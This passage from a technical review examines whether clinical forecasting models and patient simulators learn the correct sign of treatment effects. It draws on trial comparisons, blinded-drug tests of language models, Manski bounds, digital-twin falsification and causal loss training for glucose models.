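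The paper plots some of the published figures as changes from baseline, whereas HealthFormer's figures are differences from a control arm. The LIFE trial, for example, compared losartan with atenolol, another drug for high blood pressure, but the 17.4% figure is the fall within the losartan arm. People who join a trial because of a high reading tend to have a lower one next time even without treatment, and that fall is part of the 17.4%. Two of the four results for combined treatments are sums of effects that earlier researchers had estimated separately.

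Lutsker and colleagues say they do not present HealthFormer as a causal model. It learns associations between treatments and later measurements. They call this "a stronger claim than ordinary forecasting, and a weaker one than causal identification".

### How far would a guess get?

The model predicted all 41 directions correctly, but so would anyone who guessed that each treatment would help, because the treatment improved the measurement in every comparison. Cholesterol, blood pressure, glucose and weight went down, and HDL, the "good" cholesterol, went up. The paper's methods section lists two results in which a drug makes a measurement worse: statins raise HbA1c, a measure of long-term glucose, and beta-blockers lower HDL. These would have been harder to guess, but neither is among the 41 results, possibly because they did not meet the selection criteria. Those criteria, which the researchers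 set in advance, excluded drugs with fewer than 30 entries in the training data and outcomes that the model predicted poorly.

The sizes of the effects are harder to guess. The paper's text gives the published interval for 12 of the comparisons. HealthFormer's predictions fall within five of these intervals, and a guess of 7.5% for every treatment would fall within four. This comparison is biased against HealthFormer, because the 12 include most of its failures and I chose 7.5% after seeing the intervals.

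 Across all 41 comparisons, the predicted and published sizes had a correlation of 0.87, which no single guess could achieve.

The paper's supplement contains the best evidence that HealthFormer has learned something about particular drugs. In the simulations, iron raised hemoglobin but left uric acid unchanged, while allopurinol, a gout drug, changed uric acid but not hemoglobin. The model also ranked five cholesterol treatments by strength with only one pair in the wrong order. A model that predicted improvement after any drug would fail these tests. One of the supplement's checks is doubtful because it counts an unchanged HbA1c after statins as correct, although the methods section lists a rise in HbA1c as a known effect.

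HealthFormer may also have had an easier task than the glucose forecasting models. Doctors usually prescribe a statin because of a high LDL reading, which is often in the record, and LDL then stays lower for as long as the patient takes the drug. Insulin doses respond to glucose changes within minutes, and many of those changes have causes that nobody records.

Lutsker and colleagues also predicted how 200 participants in a separate nutrition trial would change over six months. For diastolic blood pressure, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.78. The model's input included diet logs, glucose readings and clinic measurements from those six months. When the model received only the starting measurements, the average correlation across six outcomes was 0.39 instead of 0.64. Even perfect predictions of each person's change would not show how much of it the diet had caused.

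### Hiding the drug from the model

A more demanding test checks whether a model predicts trial results better when it is told which drug the trial tested. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, by Alicem Koyun, applies this test to 9,996 comparisons between a treatment arm and a control arm, from 7,207 trials in the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov. The models predict the difference between the arms on the trial's main outcome.

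Each model has a *blind* copy. The blind copy gets the disease, the outcome, the entry criteria and the type of control, but no names or descriptions of the treatments. *Interventional skill* is the share of the blind copy's mean squared error (MSE) that the full model removes:

interventional skill = 1 − MSE(full) / MSE(blind)

Suppose three trials of different drugs for the same disease found benefits of 5, 15 and 25 percentage points. The blind copy cannot distinguish the trials, so it predicts 15 for each. The table compares the blind copy with two full models and with a constant guess of 5, the average benefit across all diseases.

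| Model | Predictions | MSE | Error removed compared with the constant guess | Interventional skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 5, 5, 5 | 166.7 | 0% | – |
| Blind copy | 15, 15, 15 | 66.7 | 60% | 0 |
| Full model, drugs in the right order | 10, 15, 20 | 16.7 | 90% | 0.75 |
| Full model, drugs in the wrong order | 20, 15, 10 | 150 | 10% | −1.25 |

The last model ranks the drugs backwards and still beats the constant guess. Only the comparison with the blind copy exposes it.

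Koyun trained a gradient-boosted model on trials with results posted before 2023 and tested it on 878 later comparisons with yes-or-no outcomes. Three language models predicted the same differences in outcome from a description of each trial.

| Model | Error removed, drug hidden | Error removed, drug shown | Interventional skill (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the registry | 30% | 21% | −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.05) |
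| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 57% | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 35% | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 40% | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.15) |

The registry-trained model predicted treatment effects better without the drug's name, which gave it a negative skill score. An ordinary accuracy table would not show this problem and would suggest that all four models can predict treatment effects, because they all beat the constant guess. Koyun attributes most of the negative score to the way the model encoded text. Other encodings gave scores close to zero, so the model had no detectable skill. Results from earlier trials of the same drug did not help either. Chance variation in the trials cannot explain the low scores, because it would still allow a skill of 0.87 for the registry-trained model and 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 5, the frontier model in the test.

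Koyun then swapped the descriptions of the two arms. This should reverse the sign of the predicted effect, because if a drug beats a placebo by 10 points, the placebo trails the drug by 10 points. Claude Sonnet 5 reversed its prediction in 86% of the swaps, and the registry-trained model did so in 7%. In another test, Koyun replaced the treatment with an unrelated drug, such as an allergy pill in trials for heart disease or diabetes. Claude Sonnet 5's squared error was then 87% higher than when its input named no drug.

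These tests show that the language model's predictions depend on which drug goes to which arm. The predictions could still be wrong, because a model that had every drug's effect backwards would also reverse its answer when the drugs are swapped.

### What the models could already know

The blind copy still has some clues about which drug was tested. For example, a trial whose participants have ulcerative colitis and have never taken a biologic drug is probably testing an advanced treatment of that kind. From the blind description, Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the class of drug in 45% of cases and the exact drug in 21%, compared with 2% and 1% by chance. Interventional skill therefore measures only what the drug's identity adds to these clues, so it understates how much the predictions depend on the treatment.

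Memorization could instead make a language model look more skilled than it is. Claude Sonnet 5's training data run to January 2026, so it may have seen the result of any trial in the test. Llama 3.1's knowledge cutoff is December 2023, so it could not have seen the results of 217 comparisons. Its skill was 0.01 on these and 0.10 on the others. The interval for the difference, −0.24 to +0.06, includes zero, so the test can neither confirm nor rule out memorization.

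A language model that has not memorized a trial's result may still have read textbooks and reports of earlier trials. Koyun considers this the likely source of Claude Sonnet 5's skill. The model's score of 0.20 is therefore a rough measure of how well general medical knowledge predicts trial results when the answer is not obvious. It does not show that a model can learn drug effects from patients' records. The model was also overconfident, since its 90% intervals contained the real result in only 70% of cases.

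Researchers have not tested HealthFormer this way. They could replace each drug in its simulations with an unnamed treatment for the same condition and measure how much less accurate the predicted effect sizes become.

### Observational studies that imitate a trial

Analyses of observational records can come close to trial results when researchers design them around a single question. In a *target trial emulation*, researchers specify the trial they want to imitate, including who can join, which treatments to compare, when follow-up starts and which outcome to count. They then select matching patients from the records and adjust for recorded differences between them.

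Wang and Schneeweiss, in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023), report on RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that used insurance claims to emulate 32 drug trials, two of which were still running. The correlation between its estimates and the trial results was 0.82. In the 16 cases where the data allowed a close imitation, the correlation was 0.93. It was 0.53 in the other 16, according to Becaris Publishing's *Can real-world evidence studies replicate the results of randomized clinical trials?*

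The project chose trials that claims data could plausibly imitate. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader review of 106 pairs of emulations and trials. The correlation between their estimates was 0.58 across all pairs and 0.83 among the 62 closest imitations. The emulation's estimate fell within the trial's 95% interval in 69% of all pairs and 79% of the closest ones.

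HealthFormer reached a similar figure, 73%, on a different task. It predicted changes in laboratory values and other measurements, while most emulations estimated effects on events such as deaths and heart attacks, often comparing one active drug with another. The width of the trials' intervals also matters, because a prediction is more likely to fall within a wide interval.

When an emulation and a trial disagree, the reason is often a difference in design. In *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, Heyard and colleagues analyzed 29 pairs of trials and emulations from RCT-DUPLICATE and linked much of the disagreement to three features: treatment that began in the hospital, where claims data do not show it; trials that made patients stop an existing drug; and drugs that took a long time to work. The patients may also differ. Wang and colleagues describe two emulations in which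 98.8% of the patients were men, compared with 66% in the trials.

A poor choice of starting point can even reverse an estimated effect. The IDEAL trial compared early and late starts of dialysis. A Swedish emulation of the trial found death rates 3–4% lower with an early start, consistent with the trial's results. Conventional analyses found the opposite association because they mishandled time. For example, patients who start late must first survive long enough to start, so counting only those who reach dialysis makes waiting look safer than it is.

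Less carefully matched studies are less reliable. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, an analysis of 29 reviews, finds that observational studies and trials agree closely on average. However, 17.6% of the comparisons had statistically significant differences in opposite directions.

These results show that observational records can contain enough information to recover a treatment effect. But in each emulation, people chose the comparison, the starting point and the confounders, and ordinary training of a sequence model includes none of these decisions. The researchers in the review also had an advantage because the trial results were already published when they did the emulations.

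### The case for patient world models

Some researchers call their sequence models *world models*, meaning that the models simulate how a patient's condition will develop in response to actions. In *EHRWorld*, Mu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained such models on 110,513 hospital stays, excluding a small test set. They argue that a medical world model could be a foundation for systems that estimate the causal effects of clinical actions.

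EHRWorld's results support part of that ambition. When its largest model simulated whole hospital stays, 72% of its numerical predictions were within 25% of the real value, compared with 67% for GPT-5.2, a much more general model. Its errors also grew more slowly over a long simulation. This is progress, because a simulator has to stay accurate for more than a few steps to be useful for comparing treatments.

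But the tests always gave the model the treatments that the patients had received. As in the earlier noon forecast, those treatments carry information about how the patient was doing. The model also received diagnoses from the discharge summary, which doctors write at the end of the stay. A model that had insulin's effect backwards could do well under these conditions. Mu and colleagues call their training "causal", but the procedure they describe only prevents the model from seeing later entries. They leave comparing alternative treatments to future work.

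*Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* likewise suggests that such models could supplement clinical trials. It tested its model by raising the age or a laboratory value in the records of COVID-19 patients and checking whether the simulations changed as expected. More simulated patients died when the record showed a higher level of C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation. A model that had learned only associations would predict the same, because the protein marks severe illness whether or not it causes deaths.

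This gap is common. Koyun screened 447 clinical papers from workshops at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, and found 26 that modeled a patient's clinical course or a trial arm. None of the 26 abstracts reported both representing the treatment and checking the model against a real trial arm. HealthFormer's comparison with trials is therefore a step forward, even though its test of direction was easy. The evidence for world models is still mixed. In the test by Lyu and colleagues described in the previous section, the intensive care model TWICE missed most of the benefit of dexamethasone that the RECOVERY trial had found.

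### What a trial's average leaves out

A model's agreement with a trial supports its predictions only for people like those who took part. Trials often exclude patients who are very old, pregnant or ill with several diseases, and the model may be wrong about them even if it matches the trial exactly. HealthFormer's artificial patients also differ from a trial's participants, because they match the participants' published averages but not everything that made those people eligible.

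An average can also hide opposite effects. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 20 mmHg in half the patients and raises it by 10 mmHg in the other half. The average effect in the trial would be a fall of 5 mmHg. A model that predicted this fall for everyone would match the trial but predict the wrong direction for half the patients. Trials can compare subgroups, such as men and women, but they usually cannot show what the other treatment would have done for a particular person.

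Finally, trials cover only a small share of the questions that a patient model can take as input. Most trials compare two or three fixed plans over weeks or years. A person with diabetes may want to know whether to take two or three units of insulin at 1 pm, after half a lunch and a long walk, and no trial has made that comparison. Researchers also post results for only a minority of the trials that are due to report them, so the posted results in the registry are a selective sample.

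## What can be tested when there is no trial and no known effect?

If nobody has run a trial and nobody knows the direction of a treatment's effect, a researcher can test a model only against existing records. Those records can sometimes prove that the model is wrong about the treatment, even if doctors chose treatments for unrecorded reasons, but they can't prove that it is right. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026) develops a general test of this kind and applies it to a simulator of human physiology.

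### Why records can refute a twin but not certify it

Cornish and colleagues call a digital twin *interventionally correct* if, for every starting state and every sequence of actions, its simulated futures have the same distribution as the real futures would. If 30% of patients with certain starting measurements would die under a plan, 30% of the twin's simulated patients should die too. The twin doesn't have to predict what happens to any one patient. A user could choose between plans by simulating them with such a twin.

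Records alone can't establish that a twin is correct for any plan that some patients did not follow, because nobody knows how those patients would have done under it. If their outcomes under the plan would have been different, the recorded data would stay the same but the plan's true result would change, and a twin that had been correct would be wrong. No test that uses only the recorded data can distinguish the two cases.

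Assuming no unmeasured confounding would close this gap, but Cornish and colleagues consider the assumption rarely true of typical data. Their example is a twin of a car. Hard braking stops a car with new brake pads but makes a car with old pads skid. Drivers with old pads know this and brake gently, so hard braking always works in the data, which do not include the age of the pads. A twin that describes only cars with new pads therefore matches the data better than one that correctly includes the skids.

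They instead look for something that must be true if the twin is correct, and check whether it is false. A single failed check shows that the twin is wrong, but passing any number of them doesn't show that it is right.

### The worst case for the missing outcomes

The test builds on a bound that the economist Charles Manski published in 1990. Suppose that an outcome lies between 0 and 1, where 1 is best, and that 30% of patients got a treatment and had an average outcome of 0.6. Nobody knows how the other 70% would have done with the treatment, but their average must also lie between 0 and 1. The average if everyone had been treated is therefore

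at least 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.18

at most 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.88

A twin that predicts an average of 0.95 under treatment is wrong, whatever reasons the doctors had for treating some patients and not others. A twin that predicts 0.5 passes the test, but it would also pass if the true average were 0.2. The bound is 0.7 wide because 70% of patients were untreated, and data on more patients would not make it narrower.

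This bound can't determine the sign of a treatment effect. Suppose the untreated patients had an average outcome of 0.5. By the same reasoning, the average if nobody had been treated lies between 0.35 and 0.65, so the effect lies between −0.47 (0.18 − 0.65) and +0.53 (0.88 − 0.35).

The range for the effect includes zero regardless of the data. Every treated patient might have scored 1 without the treatment and every untreated patient might have scored 0 with it, in which case the treatment helped nobody. The opposite is also possible, in which case it harmed nobody.

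A twin that predicts 0.5 with treatment and 0.4 without therefore passes, and it would also pass if the two predictions were swapped. The bound can detect a sign reversal only if the twin also predicts an extreme average for at least one plan.

### Plans with several steps

For a plan with several steps, Manski's bound covers a fraction of the outcome's range equal to the share of patients who did not follow the whole plan. If 80% of the remaining patients stay on the plan at each step, 41% complete four steps and 11% complete ten, so the bound covers 59% of the range for a four-step plan and 89% for a ten-step plan. Few patients follow any exact sequence of doses for ten steps, so for long plans the bound excludes almost no values.

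Cornish and colleagues narrow it by asking about patients who respond to the plan in a certain way. Take an invented example with 1,000 patients and a plan to give fluids for two hours:

- In the first hour, 800 patients get fluids and 200 do not.
- Of the 800, 400 then have low blood pressure, and 360 of these get fluids again.
- The other 400 have normal pressure, and 40 of these get fluids again.

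In total, 400 patients followed the plan, so Manski's bound covers 60% of the range. Manski's bound can't be computed for only the patients who would have low pressure after an hour of fluids, because nobody knows which of the 200 patients who got no fluids belong to this group. Cornish and colleagues keep all 200 in the calculation and assume the worst about their outcomes, which can only make the bound wider than necessary. That gives 600 patients, of whom 360 (60%) followed the plan, so the bound covers 40% of the range.

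They prove that nobody can improve on this bound without adding assumptions. They also prove, for a simple case, that no useful bound exists for patients with one exact value of a continuous measurement, such as a blood pressure of 83.2. The test therefore has to group patients by ranges of values.

### Testing Pulse on sepsis patients

Cornish and colleagues applied the test to Pulse, the physiology simulator that Yu and Ha used to check treatment changes. They compared it with the records of 11,677 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, a database from a Boston hospital's intensive care units. The test covered the first four hours of each stay. In every hour, a patient could get one of five levels of intravenous fluids and one of five levels of vasopressors, which makes 25 possible treatments. The test had four steps:

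1. The researchers used 583 of the patients to choose what to test. Each choice combined a measurement, a sequence of treatments and a group of patients, defined by sex, age and whether the measurement was above or below its median.
2. They calculated the lower and upper bound for each choice from the other 11,094 patients.
3. They started Pulse with real patients' data, gave the simulated patients the same treatments, and averaged the measurement over those who fell into the group. This took 26,115 simulations.
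4. They rejected a hypothesis if Pulse's average lay outside the bound by more than chance could explain.

Measurements such as glucose have no natural minimum and maximum, so the researchers cut off values below the 20th and above the 80th percentile of similar patients. For the margin of error they used Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any quantity with a limited range and for any number of patients n:

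margin = range × √(ln(2/α) / 2n)

Here α is the accepted risk of a false rejection. With 600 patients and an α of 5%, the margin is about 6% of the range. The researchers also corrected for the number of tests, so that the risk of any false rejection stayed below 5%. At the strictest threshold, this correction raises the margin to about 10%.

They tested 1,442 hypotheses, half about lower bounds and half about upper bounds, and rejected 85.

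| Measurement | Rejected | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride | 24 | 94 |
| Sodium | 21 | 94 |
| Potassium | 13 | 94 |
| Skin temperature | 10 | 86 |
| Calcium | 5 | 88 |
| Glucose | 5 | 96 |
| Carbon dioxide pressure | 3 | 70 |
| Bicarbonate | 2 | 90 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 2 | 154 |
| Five others, including heart rate | 0 | 576 |

Pulse's values were consistently too low for chloride and skin temperature and too high for sodium and glucose. A developer could use this to decide what to repair, and a user could rely less on those outputs.

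The results are weak evidence of whether Pulse gets the effects of fluids and vasopressors right. The version tested let users set the starting values of only seven characteristics, such as age, heart rate and blood pressure, and started everything else at a default value. Of the 85 rejections, 83 concern measurements that started at a default. Many of the errors may therefore come from starting the patient in the wrong state rather than from getting the response to treatment wrong.

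Manski's original bounds led to 22 rejections out of 690 hypotheses, while the bounds for groups led to 85. A less cautious method for calculating the margin of error, which is only approximately valid, raised the number for the group bounds to 281. Some rejections came from bounds that covered about 70% of the range, so even a wide bound can expose a large error.

Comparing Pulse directly with the recorded patients could have misled the researchers. In one case for bicarbonate, Pulse's average was fairly close to the average for patients who had followed the plan, yet the test rejected Pulse. In another case the two averages were further apart, but the test did not reject Pulse, because the patients who followed the plan may have been unlike the rest.

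### Accuracy under a plan that only some patients followed

A researcher who assumes no unmeasured confounding can learn much more. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, estimate how accurate a model's predictions would be if everyone had followed a given plan. They use each patient's data only until the patient departs from the plan. They then weight the remaining patients by the inverse of their probability of keeping to it, as in the zidovudine study, and compute the usual accuracy measures.

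An invented example shows why the weights matter. Half of 1,000 patients are severely ill, and the rest are mildly ill. Without a drug, 60% of the severely ill and 20% of the mildly ill would die. The drug lowers both figures by 10 percentage points, and doctors give it to 80% of the severely ill and 20% of the mildly ill. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 40% of all patients would die without the drug.

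The 500 untreated patients are mostly mild cases, and only 140 of them (28%) died, so the model would fail a simple check. Weighting counts each of the 100 untreated severe cases five times and each of the 400 untreated mild cases 1.25 times. The weighted death rate is 40%, so the model passes.

But if nobody recorded severity, every untreated patient gets the same weight and the estimate stays at 28%. Among the treated patients, 210 of 500 (42%) died. A model that predicts 28% without the drug and 42% with it would get a perfect score under both plans. The true figures are 40% without the drug and 30% with it, so the model has reversed the sign of the drug's effect, and the check would miss this because its estimates contain the same error.

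Keogh and van Geloven applied the method to 43,190 people on the US waiting list for a liver transplant. Their models predicted the risk of dying, or of leaving the list because of worsening health, within three years. The average predicted risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. The estimated number of events was 0.98 times the predicted number without a transplant and 1.06 times with one. The models ranked patients fairly well by their risk without a transplant, ordering 75% of pairs correctly, but this figure fell to 56% for their risk with a transplant.

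In simulations that deliberately violated the method's assumptions, the accuracy estimates became biased, but they were still closer to the truth than the simple check's in about 90% of comparisons.

Machine-learning researchers use similar weights for *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates the average outcome under a new treatment policy from records made under an old one. This could show whether following a model's advice would help patients. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) explains that the standard methods also assume no unmeasured confounding and their estimates become very unstable when the two policies differ a lot.

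### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

*Sensitivity analysis* replaces the assumption of no hidden confounder with a question about how strong one would have to be to change the result. In the example without recorded severity, the death rate was 14 percentage points higher with the drug. Suppose a hidden cause is more common among treated patients and adds the same amount to everyone's risk of death. Then

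true effect = 14 − (difference in how common the cause is × risk it adds)

The sign flips if the term in brackets is more than 14 points.

| How much more common the cause is among treated patients | Added risk needed to flip the sign |
|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 70 percentage points |
| 40 percentage points | 35 percentage points |
| 60 percentage points | 23 percentage points |

Severity was 60 percentage points more common among treated patients and added 40 points of risk, so it raised the treated group's risk by 0.6 × 40 = 24 points relative to the untreated group. The true effect is therefore 14 − 24 = −10 points. An analyst without data on severity could still ask a clinician whether a hidden cause of the required strength is plausible.

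The effect of adjusting for recorded causes helps show how much a hidden cause might matter. In the zidovudine study, adjusting for recorded measurements lowered the death-rate ratio from 3.55 to 0.74, a factor of almost five. If adjusting for a hidden cause raised the ratio by a factor of only 1.35, the estimated benefit would disappear.

The same approach can narrow Manski's bound. In the earlier example, treated patients had an average outcome of 0.6 and untreated patients 0.5. Assume that if both groups had received the same care, their averages would have differed by at most D, which can't be determined from the records. The effect then lies between 0.1 − D and 0.1 + D, so the treatment helps on average if D is below 0.1. Cornish and colleagues note that such limits narrow the bounds but make the result less robust, because the limits may be wrong.

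Knowing the direction of the bias is sometimes enough to determine the sign of the effect. If doctors treated the patients who would have done worse under either option, the effect in this example is at least +0.1. But that assumption determines the sign only when treated patients did better despite being sicker. When they did worse, as in most of the reversals described so far, the treatment could be either helpful or harmful.

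### Why accuracy after deployment is no proof

Another possible test is to put a model into use and see whether its predictions stay accurate. The hypothetical cancer center from the first section, which stopped giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumors, shows why this test can be unreliable.

In a hypothetical example, 500 patients have slow-growing tumors and 500 have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second would survive for six months. Without it, survival would still be 60% in the first group but would fall to 20% in the second.

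| | Radiotherapy for everyone | Radiotherapy only for slow-growing tumors |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumors | 300 | 300 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumors | 200 | 100 |
| Share of survivors whose tumors grew slowly | 60% | 75% |
| Share of deaths with fast-growing tumors | 60% | 67% |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

For a model that sorts patients into two groups, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that the AUROC is the average of the two percentages in the table. In this example, it rises from 0.60 to 0.71 while 100 more patients die. Their simulations also include harmful policies that raised the AUROC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

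Conversely, a model's measured performance can fall because the model helps patients. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of models that predict which patients will soon return to the hospital, so that staff can prevent it. If the high-risk group would have had twice the readmission rate of the low-risk group, and prevention halves it, the two groups end up with the same rate. The model's AUROC then falls to 0.5, which is no better than random guessing.

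Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUROC means in a simple setting, where doctors previously treated either everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups.

| Treated before | Treated after | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Only patients expected to do well | harmful | beneficial |
| No one | Only patients expected to do well | beneficial | harmful |
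| Everyone | Only patients expected to do badly | beneficial | harmful |
| No one | Only patients expected to do badly | harmful | beneficial |

A rise in accuracy is therefore as likely to appear in a harmful row as in a beneficial one, and interpreting it requires knowing both the old and new treatment policies. The table is meant for reviewing models already in use, not for approving new ones.

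Comparing predicted with observed survival would reveal a change at the cancer center, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors and only 20% survived. But the usual response to such a gap is to update the model, which would then predict 20%. That prediction would be accurate under the new policy and would seem to justify withholding the therapy.

Acting on a model can also remove the evidence against it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies patients ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, if their predicted survival is below 10%. If the rule excludes everyone who has had a stem-cell transplant, nobody will notice when better machines could save some of them. With no treated patients in that group, Manski's bound for survival with ECMO runs from 0% to 100%.

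*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that such predictions prevent learning even when they don't change the outcome. Suppose doctors withdraw treatment because a model predicts death, and the patient would have died anyway. The death seems to confirm the prediction, but doctors can't learn from it whether the patient would have survived with continued treatment.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that guidance from US and European drug regulators on monitoring medical AI focuses mainly on predictive performance. They recommend a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and then compares patient outcomes between the two groups. Comparing patients before and after deployment is less reliable, because other aspects of care may also have changed. The trial tests the decisions people make with the model, so a good result would not show that every treatment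 effect the model predicts has the right sign.

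## Can training be changed so that the model learns the right direction?

A failed test shows that a model is wrong. To correct the model, researchers have to change either how they train it or the data they use, because training for accuracy can reward a reversed effect.

### From physiological equations to black boxes

Zou and colleagues compared a series of models, each with less of the physiology built in and more left to learn in training. Each model forecast the glucose of people with type 1 diabetes for the 30 minutes after exercise, using data from the preceding four hours.

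| Model | What the researchers fixed | What training decided |
|---|---|---|
| UVA/Padova equations | every equation | the constants in the equations |
| Equations with changing constants | a shorter set of equations | how the constants vary over time |
| The same with a correction | a shorter set of equations | also a neural network's correction to each equation |
| Mechanistic neural ODE | which quantities may influence which | the equations themselves |
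| Five black-box networks | no physiology | everything |

An ordinary differential equation (ODE) gives the rate at which a quantity changes. The three models in the middle of the table are *hybrids* of physiology and machine learning. When trained only for prediction, they generally forecast better than both the pure equations and the black boxes.

The researchers then had each model simulate the same session with three different interventions and pick the intervention that gave the highest average glucose. More flexible models made more mistakes. For most of the hybrids and black boxes, the error rate was statistically indistinguishable from two thirds, the rate expected from random guessing.

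A hybrid model can lose the sign of a treatment's effect. Suppose a quantity s changes at the rate −as + bx + c, where x is a treatment and a, b and c are positive. More treatment then always raises s. A mechanistic neural ODE replaces this expression with a neural network f(s, x), which allows x to influence s but no longer fixes the direction of that influence.

An error rate of two thirds is about what random guessing among three doses would produce, which suggests that the models got some signs right and others wrong. A model with every sign reversed would never pick the right dose, so its error rate would be 100%. One would expect a mix of right and wrong signs if meals and insulin move together so closely that the signs are hard to determine from the data.

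### A penalty for picking the wrong intervention

Zou and colleagues use the known order of some treatments' effects to define a *causal loss*, which penalizes a model for picking the wrong intervention:

1. The program takes a recorded session and writes K different interventions into it, with K = 3 in their experiments.
2. The model forecasts glucose under each one. A score u reduces each forecast to a single number, here the average glucose.
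3. A *softmax* turns the scores into shares that add up to one: qᵢ = exp(φuᵢ) / Σ exp(φuⱼ). A larger φ gives more of the total to the highest score.
4. The causal loss is the *cross-entropy*, −ln(q), for the intervention known to have the highest score.
5. Training minimizes (1 − α) × prediction loss + α × causal loss, where α is a weight between 0 and 1.

The softmax is necessary because training adjusts the model in small steps. A right-or-wrong score would not change when a forecast moved slightly, so it would not indicate which way to adjust the model.

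This example uses three doses of carbohydrate, with φ = 0.1 per mg/dL. The correct answer is 100 grams. The table shows the causal loss for five invented models.

| Model | Forecast with 0 g | With 50 g | With 100 g | Share for 100 g | Causal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 150 | 140 | 130 | 9% | 2.41 |
| Ignores carbohydrate | 150 | 150 | 150 | 33% | 1.10 |
| Right order | 150 | 160 | 170 | 67% | 0.41 |
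| Right winner, wrong order below it | 160 | 150 | 170 | 67% | 0.41 |
| Huge effect | 150 | 200 | 250 | 99% | 0.01 |

The reversed model has the highest loss, so training moves away from it. But the loss depends only on the top-ranked option, so the fourth model gets no extra penalty for predicting that 50 grams lowers glucose. Zou and colleagues plan to develop a loss that covers the whole ranking. The causal loss also favors the largest effect, even if it is unrealistic, and only the prediction loss can counteract this.

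How large α must be depends on why the model learned the wrong direction. If two inputs move together, the reversed model may fit a small sample only slightly better, with a prediction loss of 1.00 against 1.04 for the right model. With the causal losses from the table, the right model has the lower combined loss once α exceeds 2%.

Confounding is harder to correct. In the earlier example of a drug given for a hidden need, the reversed forecaster had an error of 0.8 and the true effect an error of 4. With the same causal losses, α would have to exceed 62% for the true effect to have a lower total loss than the reversed one. Before α reached that level, training would probably produce a compromise with a lower total loss than either. A slope of −0.1, for example, ranks the doses correctly and has an error of only 1.41, although the drug's real effect is ten times as large.

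### Results with simulated and real sessions

Zou and colleagues first tried the loss on simulated data from one equation:

dy/dt = −y + x₁ − x₂, where x₂ = 1.5 x₁ + a little noise

Here x₁ represents carbohydrate and x₂ represents insulin, as in the earlier example of a fixed dosing ratio. The generated dataset had 600 sequences for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. When trained only to predict, the mechanistic neural ODE and the black-box models often chose the wrong intervention. Even a small weight on the causal loss quickly separated the effects of x₁ and x₂.

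The real data came from T1DEXI, a study of exercise in 497 adults with type 1 diabetes. After selecting younger participants with complete records, the researchers had 143 exercise sessions from 78 people. For each session, they drew one of four sets of interventions at random:

- adding 0, 50 or 100 grams of carbohydrate;
- adding 0, 2.5 or 5 units of insulin;
- adding nothing, 50 grams of carbohydrate or 10 units of insulin;
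- replacing the heart rate after exercise with a typical pattern for aerobic, interval or resistance training.

As α rose, every hybrid and black-box model made fewer causal errors, and the hybrids improved faster. The hybrids also stayed accurate at forecasting over a wide range of α, while the black boxes' accuracy was more sensitive to α. The best hybrids forecast better and made fewer causal errors than the pure equations, which made some errors because they omit parts of the body's response to exercise.

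In these data, learning the right direction barely reduced accuracy. One reason may be that the researchers included only people whose pumps did not adjust insulin automatically. This removed much of the feedback from glucose to dose, and that feedback makes a reversed effect a better predictor. The same loss function might reduce accuracy more with records from an automated pump.

Zou and colleagues also tested the effect of incorrect knowledge by giving the mechanistic neural ODE a false answer for 5%, 10% or 20% of the training sets. Any positive α still led to fewer causal errors than training for prediction alone, but when many answers were false, a high α worked less well than a moderate one. These mistakes were random, so the correct answers outnumbered them. If experts are wrong about a drug, every label for that drug will be wrong in the same way, and the model will learn their mistake.

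### Building the direction into the model

Another approach restricts the model. Miller, Foti and Fox (2020), in *Learning Insulin-Glucose Dynamics in the Wild*, kept the UVA/Padova equations and let a neural network vary some of their parameters over time, such as a person's sensitivity to insulin. They trained this hybrid model on 120 days of records from each of two people and tested it on the following month. A recurrent network predicted better up to half an hour ahead, but the hybrid's average error was 27% lower at two hours ahead and 36% lower at six.

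Miller and colleagues also simulated four cases: a 50-gram meal, 8 units of insulin, both, and neither. The recurrent network responded to the meal but gave similar forecasts with and without the insulin. The equations with fixed constants overreacted, with forecast glucose falling to zero within three to four hours. The hybrid's forecasts moved in the expected direction for both inputs and were more stable.

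*Forecasting with Sparse but Informative Variables* (Rubin-Falcone, Lee and Wiens, 2023) uses separate networks for insulin and carbohydrate. These networks run only when the last two hours include a dose or a meal. The program discards outputs with the wrong sign and adds the rest to the main network's internal state. On simulated data, the method's root-mean-square error was 13.07 mg/dL, compared with 14.14 for the best standard network. Removing the sign restriction barely changed the error (13.12). On real records from 12 people, the restriction helped, but the whole method's advantage was small (20.16 against 20.36).

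This design encourages the right sign but doesn't guarantee it, because the main network also receives the insulin record and can use it without restriction. Rubin-Falcone and colleagues showed that the model relies on the restricted networks, since randomly switching their signs after training more than doubled the error. But they did not test how the forecast changes when only the dose changes.

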